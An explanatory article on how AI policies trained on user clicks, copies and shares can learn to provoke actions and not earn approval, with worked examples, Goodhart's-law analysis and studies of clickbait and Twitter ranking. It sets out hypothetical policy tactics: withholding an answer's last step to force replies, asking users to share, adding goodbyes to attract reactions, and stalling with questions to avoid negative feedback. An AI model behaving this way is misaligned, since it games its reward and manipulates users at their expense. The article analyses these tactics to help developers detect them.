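# Policies that learn to provoke user actions rather than earn user approval

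## What does a click, a copy or a share tell a system about approval?

Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants and recommender systems (software that picks videos, posts or products for each user) log clicks, copies, shares, acceptances and emoji reactions, and train the next version partly on these logs. They want to know whether users approved of an output, meaning that they saw it and judged that it served them well. Approval usually leaves no trace in the logs, and some outputs prompt actions far more readily than others, so actions are only a partial sign of approval. A system trained on actions can therefore raise its score either by producing outputs that more users approve of, or by producing outputs that draw more actions from the same amount of approval, or from none.

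### Policies, rewards and reward models

Researchers call the trained system a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that produces an output for each input. For a chatbot, the input is the conversation so far and the output is the next response. Training also needs a reward, which is a number attached to each output. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developers' reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely, regardless of why a response scored well.

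The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, illustrates the training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A policy that maximises this reward therefore makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real formula is more complicated and allows for the size of the suggestion, among other things. This kind of reward is action-based because it depends on what the user did, and the quality of the code affects it only by affecting whether the user accepts.

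Cursor can read its reward straight from the log. In most chatbot training, nobody judges each response the policy writes, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score. A reward model usually takes in a piece of text and outputs a single number, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The standard kind learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. If the two scores differ by d, the model puts the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response at 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A gap of 0 means even odds and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The policy then trains against the predicted score, which stands in for human judgement and can be wrong in ways the policy learns to exploit. A developer who has logs instead of comparisons can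 train a reward model to predict the chance of a click or a copy, then train the policy against that prediction in the same way.

### Why developers turn to what users do

Explicit feedback is the ratings and comparisons that people give on request. Implicit feedback is whatever a developer can infer from ordinary use. The first argument for using implicit feedback is that explicit feedback is expensive. Getting the most out of paid comparisons costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, according to Lambert, who describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. A typical contract runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and buyers discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Comparisons also work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a developer whose model has since changed may have to buy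 new comparisons.

Few users give feedback when asked. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They found that users rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. They suggest that people have no reason to interrupt their work to rate a machine.

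Cursor's Tab model, by contrast, handles over 400 million requests a day, and every suggestion it shows ends in an acceptance or a rejection. Jackson and colleagues need 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. That speed keeps the data on-policy, meaning it comes from the version being trained. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the full cycle takes about five hours for Composer, Cursor's coding agent.

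Implicit feedback carries information about quality. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on what users wrote next in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, without using paired comparisons. On the hardest part of one standard test, which checks whether length and style mislead a reward model, their larger model scored 69.7%, against 62.8% for the best of the conventional models they compared. It did worse than most of them on another test. Results improved when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users, a variety that a panel of paid annotators would struggle to supply. However, these models learned from written messages, in which users can explain what went wrong, and a click or a copy contains no such explanation.

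Which user action a developer can use to gauge approval depends on the product. Nam and colleagues point out that acceptance rates suit autocomplete but not a chat assistant, where users often have nothing to accept. In chat, the possible signals are copying, sharing and reacting.

### Approval times readiness to act

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, wrote down a small model of how such a record comes about. They use copying to stand for any recorded action. Three quantities, each either 0 or 1, describe what happens when a user reads a response:

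- Y* is 1 if the user approves of the response.
- T is 1 if the user is in a position to act on that approval.
- Y is 1 if the log shows a copy.

The model is Y = Y* × T, where Y* is whether the user approves, T is whether the user is ready to act, and Y is whether the log shows a copy. A copy appears if both conditions hold, and otherwise the log shows nothing. The developer sees Y but not Y* or T.

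For example, a student writing an essay might ask a chatbot when a treaty was signed, intending to paste the answer into a document. Another person might tell the chatbot about a miserable day at work and have no use for a copy of the reply, however kind it is.

| Approval (Y*) | Readiness (T) | Copy in the log (Y) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The student gets a clear answer and copies it |
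| 0 | 1 | 0 | The student gets a muddled answer and leaves it |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | The unhappy worker finds the reply comforting and chats on |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The unhappy worker finds the reply glib and chats on |

The second row, which Wang and colleagues label "negative and active", makes sense if T means readiness to give feedback. In their example, the student doesn't copy a bad answer but would have copied a good one. They describe T as whether the user gives feedback, but a log can't show that a user declined to copy an answer. A developer who knew that T was 1 could read the missing copy as disapproval. Because the log doesn't show T, the second row looks the same as the third and fourth.

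Across many users, the share who copy a response equals the share who approve of it multiplied by the action propensity, which is the share of approving users who copy. Wang and colleagues also assume that, for a given prompt and response, approval and readiness are independent. This assumption is convenient for estimation but easy to doubt, since a delighted user is probably readier to share an answer than one who found it merely adequate. The equation holds without the assumption, as long as the propensity refers to approving users only.

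The experiments in the same paper cannot show how well the equation describes real people. They tested a method for recovering approval from incomplete records, using actions simulated from datasets that already contained ratings. The equation also rules out misclicks, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. For the same reason, it rules out a user who copies a terrible answer to show a colleague how bad it is.

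Even a system trained on a perfect measure of approval would be rewarded for some bad outputs, because users can be wrong. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be satisfied with code that is plausible but subtly incorrect. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that users tend to praise a chatbot when it goes along with an improper request.

### Why silence is not disapproval

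Three of the four rows in the table end in 0, but the user in one of those three, the comforted worker, was satisfied. The simplest way to train on such data treats every response that nobody copied as bad, including the one that comforted the worker.

Records of real conversations suggest that many satisfied users may not say so. Peng and colleagues took 10,000 WildChat exchanges and used a language model to classify each user's next message by whether it judged the previous response. About 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. A rule that treated the absence of praise as disapproval would mark 99% of the responses as failures. The researchers read a sample by hand and found that most of the neutral messages were new requests. They also suspected that when a neutral message came within two turns of praise on the same topic, the user had liked the responses in between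 too. This was true in 90% of the cases they checked. They checked only 20, so the figure is rough, but they relied on it to relabel about 12,000 neutral messages as positive.

Nam and colleagues found the same imbalance among Google's developers, with about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. They suggest this is because a complaint can get the user a better answer, while thanks get the user nothing. People probably take other actions for practical reasons too. They copy text because they need it somewhere else, and share an itinerary because a friend is coming along. If so, how often an approving user acts depends on what the action is useful for, which varies with the kind of output.

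This variation produces selection bias, a distortion that arises because some outputs are more likely than others to get recorded feedback. For example, suppose users approve of 60% of a chatbot's factual answers and copy 50% of the ones they approve of. Suppose they also approve of 90% of its conversational replies but copy only 2% of the ones they approve of.

| Per 1,000 responses | Approved | Copied | Not copied | Approved among the not copied |
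|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 600 | 300 | 700 | 300 (43%) |
| Conversational replies | 900 | 18 | 982 | 882 (90%) |

A reward model that predicts copying would score the factual answers about seventeen times as high as the conversational replies, although users approve of the replies more often. Applying the same correction to every missing copy would not fix this, because users approve of 43% of the factual answers they don't copy and 90% of the conversational replies they don't copy. Collecting more logs of the same kind would not help either, because a 30% copy rate could mean that 60% of users approve and half of them copy, or that 30% approve and all of them copy.

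Feedback is similarly uneven in real products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot gave heart reactions to about 0.1% of messages, and that these reactions clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

Researchers on recommender systems faced an earlier version of this problem. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) modelled a click as the product of exposure (whether the user came across the item) and relevance (whether the item suits the user). A missing click may mean only that the user never saw the item, and popular items collect clicks partly because the system shows them so often. In a chat the user has normally seen the response, so exposure matters less, and the user's own readiness to act takes its place in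 the equation.

### Actions before and after seeing the content

Wang and colleagues list both clicks and copies as examples of implicit feedback, but their equation fits copies better than clicks. Someone who copies an answer has usually read it, so approval can be part of the reason for the copy. Someone who clicks on a headline has not yet read the article, so approval of the article cannot have caused the click.

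Only what a user can see before clicking can cause the click. In *Clicks can be Cheating*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) distinguish a recommended item's exposure features, such as the title and cover image, which the user sees before clicking, from its content features, which the user finds afterwards. In their example, a user clicks on and watches two videos, and the click log records both in the same way, even though the user likes the first, which matches its title, and dislikes the second, whose title was misleading.

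A recorded click is weaker evidence of approval than a recorded copy. Apart from misclicks and odd cases, a user who copies something approves of it, whereas a user who clicks may only expect to approve or be curious. That expectation is often right when titles describe their contents fairly or the user knows the source. Clicks and approval then go together, but only as long as the titles remain accurate.

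Users can take other actions before or after they have evaluated the content. People can share an article after reading it or after seeing only the headline. A programmer who accepts a Tab suggestion has seen the code but has not run it. For Composer, Cursor also tracks whether the agent's edits stay in the codebase after the programmer has had time to find faults.

Wang, Feng and their co-authors note that likes, dislikes and reviews are far scarcer than clicks because many users are reluctant to leave any feedback after clicking. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor expect users to respond less often as coding agents take on longer tasks. But they also expect each response to show more clearly what the user thought, because it will be a response to a finished piece of work.

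## How can a policy raise its reward without improving its outputs?

Suppose a developer gives a chatbot's policy a reward of 1 when a user copies a response and 0 otherwise. Assume for now that users never copy a response they disapprove of. The average reward per response is then

R = p × e

where p is the share of users who approve and e is the action propensity. A policy can raise R even while one factor falls, as long as the other rises by more in proportion.

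### How the two factors add up

Because ln R = ln p + ln e, the percentage growth of the reward is the sum of the percentage growth of approval and of propensity, for small changes. If 60% of users approve and 5% of those copy, the reward is 0.030. Raising either approval to 66% or propensity to 5.5%, an increase of a tenth in each case, raises the reward to 0.033. Only the increase in approval satisfies more users, 60 more in every thousand. Training uses only the reward, so it reinforces both changes equally.

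One extra percentage point of approval adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the reward, while one extra point of propensity adds 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006, twelve times as much. If a point of each were equally easy to gain, training would mostly increase propensity.

One possible change to the policy makes its answers better. Another puts every answer into a short, ready-to-paste block and drops the explanations and caveats, even though some users miss them.

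| Policy | Approval (p) | Propensity (e) | Reward (p × e) | Per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0300 | 600 approvals, 30 copies |
| Better answers | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.0330 | 660 approvals, 33 copies |
| More copyable style | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0399 | 570 approvals, about 40 copies |

The copyable style earns the highest reward, although it satisfies fewer users than the baseline. Its approval is 5% lower than the baseline's but its propensity is 40% higher, so its reward is 33% higher. The better answers would have to satisfy 80% of users to match that reward at the baseline propensity. The copyable style would still earn a higher reward than the better answers in the table if its approval fell to 48%.

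The rise from 5% to 7% is a propensity shift, meaning a change in propensity that the policy causes by changing its behaviour. It is also reward hacking, the usual term for raising a measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose.

### How far each factor can rise

Raising approval from 60% to 100% would multiply the reward by only 1.67, while raising propensity from 5% to 100% would multiply it by 20. The smaller factor always has more room to grow, and when the action is rare, that is usually propensity. If users of Meta's chatbot approved of 60% of messages (an invented figure), the 0.1% heart rate would mean that about one approving user in 600 left a heart. Raising approval could still multiply the reward by at most 1.67, but raising propensity could multiply it by up to 600.

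These are upper limits, and no style of writing will get every satisfied user to copy. But doubling the propensity to copy from 5% to 10% would already add more reward than satisfying every user.

A policy can gain less by provoking an action that nearly every satisfied user already takes. Programmers who want a suggested line of code accept it, because that puts the code in their file. *When to Show a Suggestion* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 535 programmers at Microsoft who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and accepted about a fifth of its suggestions. If programmers accepted nearly every suggestion they approved of, they did not approve of most of the other four-fifths, and the policy can raise its reward further mainly by earning approval for more of its suggestions. Acceptance is a safer reward than a heart in this respect, although a policy can still exploit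 it by making its suggestions shorter.

### When dissatisfied users act

The equation so far assumes that dissatisfied users never act. Dropping that assumption gives

R = p × e₁ + (1 − p) × e₀

where e₁ is the chance that an approving user acts and e₀ is the chance that a dissatisfied user acts. If both chances stay fixed, one extra point of approval changes the reward by 0.01 × (e₁ − e₀). The value of approval to the policy therefore depends on the gap between the two.

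If the gap is zero, approval makes no difference to the reward. Clicks come close to this because users click before they see the content. *PushGen* (2025), which describes a system for writing video notifications, reports that clicks respond strongly to the names of idols and to specific numbers. It warns that reinforcement learning can amplify this tendency until the notifications no longer match the facts of the video. For now, the developers train the system without reinforcement learning.

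If dissatisfied users act more often than satisfied ones, the reward rises as approval falls. Kohavi (2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue rose too. Bing used the number of queries as one measure of its progress, but users who don't find an answer have to search again.

The same thing could happen in a chatbot that earns a reward whenever the user writes back. Suppose 30% of satisfied users write back, and 60% of dissatisfied users do, because they still need an answer. If 60% of users are satisfied, the average reward is 0.42, but if only 50% are, it rises to 0.45. Whether real conversations work this way depends on why people reply. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger,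 using as one signal whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. In a small study, a model that predicted this signal largely agreed with Meta's reward model of trained annotators' preferences. People who chat for entertainment probably write back when they are enjoying themselves, but people who want a problem solved may write back because the answer failed.

Message length can mislead in a similar way. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. In simulated conversations, they generated several candidate replies at each turn and kept the one that a model predicted would draw the longest messages from the user. Users wrote about three more words per message, but the share of their messages showing signs of distress rose by 2.4 percentage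 points, and the predicted chance that they would return to the app fell. Zhu and colleagues concluded that rewarding length had encouraged users to dwell on their troubles.

### Five ways to draw more actions

**A policy can make the rewarded action easier.** Suppose a user asks why their bread keeps failing to rise. An explanation of yeast and temperature would help with every future loaf, but it is awkward to copy. A policy rewarded when users copy its answers learns to give a numbered recipe instead, which the user pastes into a notes app.

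Mozannar and colleagues tested whether something similar would happen with code. They trained a model to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. They then cut off the known solutions to 164 Python problems at every possible point and had the model score the resulting pieces. When the prompt already contained a line or more of the solution, the highest-scoring piece ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it was only the first token (a word or part of a word). This bias toward short pieces did not appear when the prompt contained only the task description.

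Their explanation is that the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole suggestion, so splitting a good suggestion into pieces raises the chance of acceptance. No programmer saw these fragments, and the model had learned only from Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been short to begin with. But GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes the same concern about the real product. The original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, and GitHub realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions.

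The equation also counts approvals without measuring how much each one is worth to the user. Users may approve a short, partial suggestion more readily than a full solution because it contains less to object to, so a policy can raise p itself by splitting one useful output into several trivial ones.

A policy can raise its reward by creating the moment at which people tend to react. Suppose a user asks for three museums to visit, and the policy lists them, then wishes the user a wonderful trip and says goodbye. The goodbye doesn't improve the list, but people tend to leave a reaction when a conversation ends. Nie and colleagues found that users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end, where thanks and good wishes are common. Users also tended to give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to an early clarifying question, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups scored a long answer higher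 than a useful question. In the data from Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Users showed these patterns before any policy had trained on them.

**Asking for the action.** A policy answers a question about pasta sauce and ends by suggesting that the user share the recipe with a friend. Some satisfied users who would not have thought of sharing it now do. A few users who found the recipe mediocre may also share it because of the suggestion, so asking can raise e₀ as well as e₁.

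If a developer rewards follow-up messages, a policy can raise its reward by withholding part of an answer. For example, when a user asks for the four steps to reset a router, the policy gives three and offers to explain the last one. Almost everyone writes back, including people who are annoyed at having to, so the reward rises even though approval falls.

**Avoiding negative feedback.** If a reward subtracts points for bad reactions, a policy can score better by giving users nothing to react to. With Cursor's example reward, a suggestion with probability p of being accepted earns p − 0.25 on average, and silence earns 0. Under the same reward, a travel assistant with a 20% chance of pleasing the user can expect 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 from proposing an itinerary and 0 from asking another question about the budget, so it keeps asking questions. Scoring silence as zero makes sense in autocomplete,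 because a programmer who sees no suggestion carries on typing, but a traveller who asked for an itinerary and never gets one is worse off.

A policy can also reduce negative signals in users' messages by getting users to say less. When Zhu and colleagues chose the replies most likely to draw agreement, signs of distress fell by 1.8 percentage points, but users' messages became nearly three words shorter. The researchers attribute the fall to users disclosing less, not to their feeling better.

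### Why no intent is needed

Training favours any kind of response that scores well, so a policy can learn the copyable style without aiming for copies or having any information about users' habits. Suppose 98% of a chatbot's responses are in the baseline style, 1% are better answers and 1% are in the copyable style, and each round of training scales the share of each kind in proportion to its reward. Relative to the baseline, the better answers then grow by a factor of 1.10 per round and the copyable style by a factor of 1.33.

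After 16 rounds, the copyable style makes up 48% of responses and the better answers about 2%. After 30 rounds, the shares are 98% and 0.3%, so the better answers have become rarer even though they beat the original baseline. Average approval has fallen from 60% to 57%, although no part of the process was aimed at lowering it. Real training algorithms adjust the model's parameters instead of counting styles, but they also reinforce whatever raised the reward.

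Developers can produce the same result by hand. If a company repeatedly tests two versions of a chatbot and always keeps the one whose answers users copy more often, the chatbot will drift towards a style that gets copied, even if everyone involved believes they are improving the answers.

### When a copyable answer really is better

A more copyable answer is often a better one, though, because people copy things that are useful. A clean block of code saves time, and a short answer can be clearer than a long one. A user may also want the policy to ask a question before making a risky change.

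Evidence from coding assistants supports this. Jackson and colleagues report that the newer version of Cursor's Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accept about as many suggestions as before while seeing a fifth fewer. That looks like a real improvement, unless the accepted suggestions have become smaller. Mozannar and colleagues found that an assistant could hide a quarter of its suggestions, and that programmers had rejected about 95% of those. They add that a rejected suggestion may still have been useful, for example by giving the programmer an idea.

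If users like an answer better because it is easy to copy, the equation reflects this, since approval rises along with propensity. The copyable style in the table above is a problem because approval fell. A harder case is a user who would have approved either way but now saves ten seconds of selecting text. This user is better off, but only propensity rises, because a yes-or-no measure of approval cannot show a small gain for someone who was already satisfied.

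The developer therefore needs to know whether a change still raises approval when the action is unavailable or unrecorded. To find out, the developer can show the old and new outputs to randomly chosen users, either remove the copy button or ignore what they copy, and ask whether the response served them well. Removing the button could hide a real benefit, because a neater code block may be worth little to someone who cannot copy it. Leaving the button in place and ignoring the copies avoids that problem.

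A goodbye meant only to attract heart reactions would fail this test, as would a request to share or an answer that leaves out the fourth step. A clarifying question would pass if the request was ambiguous, but not if it only delayed the work.

A developer can detect the rise in copying long before the fall in approval. At the usual statistical settings (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), detecting a fall in approval from 60% to 57% takes about 4,200 ratings of each version. If users rate only 0.6% of responses, as Nam and colleagues found at Google, collecting that many ratings takes about 700,000 responses per version, and the people who volunteer ratings may not be typical. Detecting a rise in copying from 3% to 4% takes only about 5,400 ordinary log entries per version.

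An easier check is to look at what happens after the action. GitHub now also counts the characters of suggested code that programmers accept and then keep. Its newer model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, which suggests that programmers were not just accepting more fragments. But kept code can still be wrong, and longer suggestions can cause other problems. GitHub reports that an early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote overlong completions padded with comments, and that the company had to penalize unnecessary comments.

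### Which form of Goodhart's law is this?

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law now refers to the broader idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four forms of the law, which can occur together. All four can affect a policy trained on user actions, but they call for different remedies.

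**Regressional Goodhart** occurs when selecting for high scores also selects for whatever else raises them. It can happen without any change in user behavior. For example, a developer might generate many responses and keep those with the highest predicted copy rates. Because ln R = ln p + ln e, those responses will tend to have both higher approval (p) and higher propensity (e). If ln p and ln e are independent and normally distributed, approval's share of the gain in ln R equals its share of the total variance. With standard deviations of 0.2 for ln p and 0.8 for ln e, that share is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64), or about 6%.

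The result also depends on the correlation between approval and propensity. Approval gets a larger share of the gain if good answers tend to be copyable, and a smaller share if copyable answers tend to be worse. With these figures, approval falls once the correlation is below −0.25. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It proves that the form depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. Rare but extreme gaps make harm more likely, which is a reason to worry about a few styles with exceptionally high propensity.

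**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when the measure reaches values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A reward model is prone to this because it has to extrapolate to responses unlike any in its training data. The twelfth version of Meta's AI characters is an example. According to Nie and colleagues, a reward model trained on user traffic favoured that version in 70.7% of comparisons, against 50% to 65% for successful versions, yet in a live test a measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. When a policy adopts the copyable style, however, the reward model's prediction can be right, because users do copy more, and the policy would then succeed in a live test that counts copies.

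**Causal Goodhart** occurs when acting on a system changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a developer who uses wind-speed data to place windmills without accounting for how the windmills will affect the wind. A propensity shift similarly changes how copying relates to approval. Before training, a 3% copy rate went with 60% approval, but after the change in style, a 4% copy rate went with 57%. Their category also includes metric manipulation, in which someone sets the measure directly, as when a teacher alters test scores. The equivalent here would be adding false copy events to the log, which is an obvious case of measurement tampering.

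**Adversarial Goodhart** involves a second agent with goals of its own. One variety is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India. The British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this effect, the agent changes a cause of the measure that the regulator had overlooked or treated as constant. If the developer is the regulator and the policy is the agent, propensity is the overlooked cause. The analogy is close, although the cobra breeders acted deliberately, which a policy need not do.

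Training a policy on a score can make its replies worse even when selecting replies by the same score improves them. Zhu and colleagues built a score from 26 predicted user behaviours. When they used it to choose among candidate replies, users in simulated conversations agreed more often. When they trained a policy on it with reinforcement learning, its replies grew from 116 to 253 words with little added content, and users agreed less and disengaged more. Selection could only pick from replies that the original model already produced, while training could create new kinds of reply. For the same reason, even if a developer accurately measures propensity for the old outputs and corrects the reward for it, the correction may be wrong for the new ones.

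## What do clickbait and dark patterns show about actions without approval?

Publishers, shops and social networks competed for clicks, shares and sign-ups long before developers trained chatbots on such signals. People wrote the bait, or a ranking algorithm selected it from what people had written. Researchers have measured approval more directly in these settings than is possible with most chatbot logs, by asking users about each item or randomly varying a design.

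### Clicks that do not end in likes

The simplest way to check whether a click led to approval is to look at what the user does next. In their work on misleading titles and cover images, Wang and colleagues counted what users did after clicking on short videos on TikTok and articles on a Norwegian news site.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Clicks | Clicks that ended in a "like" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
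| TikTok videos | 18,855 | 34,756 | 1,493,532 | 589,008 | 39.4% |
| Adressa news | 31,123 | 4,895 | 1,437,540 | 998,612 | 69.5% |

On TikTok, over 60% of the videos had fewer than one like for every two clicks.

"Like" has a loose meaning in these figures. On TikTok it means giving a thumbs-up, saving the video as a favourite, or watching to the end, and on the news site it means staying on the page for more than 30 seconds. A reader who wants a football score may find it in ten seconds and leave happy, while another may read for a minute and feel cheated. So the table does not show that 61% of TikTok clicks ended in disappointment, although the paper sometimes describes clicks without likes that way.

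A recommender chooses between items, so the differences between them matter more than the average. Suppose a platform shows two videos to 1,000 people each. The one with a misleading cover gets 200 clicks and satisfies 30% of those who click, or 60 people. The one with an honest cover gets 100 clicks and satisfies 80%, or 80 people. A recommender trained on clicks ranks the misleading video higher. For every 1,000 people who are shown it instead of the honest one, the platform gains 100 clicks and loses 20 satisfied viewers. The extra clicks then enter the next round of training data and reinforce the ranking.

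Wang and colleagues scored recommenders on how well they predicted clicks that ended in likes. Two obvious remedies for clickbait did badly. Hiding titles and covers from the model made it worse in most comparisons, since people also use titles to find what they want. Training only on clicks that ended in likes lowered one standard ranking score on TikTok by 11.7%, which the researchers attributed to having less data. Training on all the clicks and then reordering each user's top 20 items by their like-to-click ratios worked better, raising the same score by about 10%. The researchers' own method, which subtracts the estimated effect of the title from the prediction, did slightly better than that.

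### Posts that ask for the reaction

People who respond to engagement bait have usually seen the whole post, but their response may have little to do with whether they liked it. *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017) gives the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" A person who presses the button is reporting their star sign. People wrote these posts because Facebook's ranking rewarded such engagement with wider reach. In December 2017 Facebook announced that it would show the posts to fewer people.

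The fact-checking site Snopes (2017) described some other forms that Facebook had named. "Vote baiting" uses the reaction buttons as an informal poll, and "share baiting" promises something in return for a share, such as entry in a contest. In a poll, dissatisfied users may be almost as likely to react as satisfied ones, because people can vote for cats over dogs without liking the post.

Facebook staff reviewed and categorised hundreds of thousands of posts to train a classifier to detect engagement bait, because counting likes could not identify it. The company demoted the posts the classifier detected and planned stricter demotions for Pages (the accounts of publishers and businesses) that used bait repeatedly. It exempted posts that ask for help, advice or recommendations, such as a report of a missing child. Such a report also asks for shares, so the rule depends on the purpose of the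 request.

The first version of the rule covered posts in English. Facebook added other languages during 2018, then comments in November 2018 and the audio of videos in January 2019. Silverman and Huang do not say that bait had moved into comments and audio, but it would still have worked there until the rule covered them. They also give no figures on how much bait disappeared or whether users liked their feeds better afterwards.

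### Why good content carries bait too

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) uses a game-theoretic model to show why competition for engagement can put bait and quality in the same item. A platform that removes everything with bait in it may therefore remove good content too.

Each creator in the game makes one item and chooses its quality, q, and its amount of gaming, g, such as sensational wording. In one simple version all users are alike, and the item's effects are:

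- engagement = q + g
- benefit to the user = q − g + 1
- cost to the creator = q + γg, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1

The 1 in the second line is what users get from an item that took no effort to make. The general model lets this number and users' tolerance for gaming vary. Users will not consume an item with a negative benefit, because they would be better off doing something else. From the remaining items, the platform shows the one with the highest engagement, and its creator earns 1.

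Gaming adds as much to engagement as quality does and costs less, so a creator competing for engagement adds gaming first. With no quality, gaming can reach 1 before users walk away. Beyond that, the creator has to add quality to make up for the annoyance. With quality of 0.5, for example, gaming can reach 1.5, which brings engagement to 2. The most engaging items therefore have the most of both. Immorlica and colleagues prove that at equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy alone, an item with more gaming never has less quality if users are alike and gaming costs something. When users differ in tolerance, the pattern holds among the items aimed at each type of user but not necessarily across all items.

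The same reasoning shows how ranking by engagement can serve users worse than picking at random. If the platform ranks by engagement and gaming takes no effort (γ = 0), every creator adds gaming until the user's benefit is zero, whatever the item's quality. If the platform instead picks at random from all acceptable items, neither quality nor gaming improves a creator's chances, so creators make plain items with q = g = 0 and users get a benefit of 1. When gaming takes effort, some creators under engagement ranking stop before the limit and users keep part of the benefit, but less than they would get from random picks.

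This result depends on effortless content having some value to users. If it has none, both methods leave users with no benefit. The result can also reverse when users differ in tolerance, because a tolerant user still benefits from an item that its creator gamed only up to a less tolerant user's limit. In examples with two types of user, engagement ranking beat random picks when the types were fairly close in tolerance and lost when they were far apart.

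Less intuitively, average quality falls as gaming takes more effort. Winning is worth 1, so no creator puts in more than 1 unit of effort. When gaming takes no effort, the best item can have a quality of 1 and gaming of 2. When γ is 0.5, a creator making the same total effort has to put two thirds of it into gaming to stay competitive, which leaves a quality of only 0.33. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that publishing the ranking formula might raise quality, since creators would no longer have to work out how to game it. But when gaming takes no effort, higher quality would not make users better off, because the gaming cancels all of it. Facebook's demotions reduce what a creator gains from bait instead of making bait harder to produce.

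Ranking content by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking it by quality. If users differ enough, each creator can expect to attract only a small group of them and has little reason to invest in quality.

Immorlica and colleagues tested for a correlation between quality and gaming, using tweets and survey answers from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). They measured gaming by how much anger readers saw in a tweet, and quality by its number of favourites. The rank correlation ranged from 0.004 to 0.138, depending on the feed and on whether the tweets were political. It was statistically significant in every case except non-political tweets in the chronological feed.

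This is weak support, because the correlations are small and a favourite is itself an action. If anger makes readers more likely to press the button, angry tweets will get more favourites without being any better, and the data will look the same as if they were better.

### What Twitter's ranking chose and what users wanted

Milli and colleagues collected the tweets for an audit that measured approval better, because they asked users directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read these tweets in random order and said how each tweet's author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see others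 like it.

Around that time, Twitter's ranking system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for two minutes. The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings normally vary).

| Rating | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
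| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets, but it would score higher than only about 52% of them on how much users wanted it. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. The ranking therefore raised engagement but barely changed how much users wanted the tweets overall, and it made them want the political tweets less.

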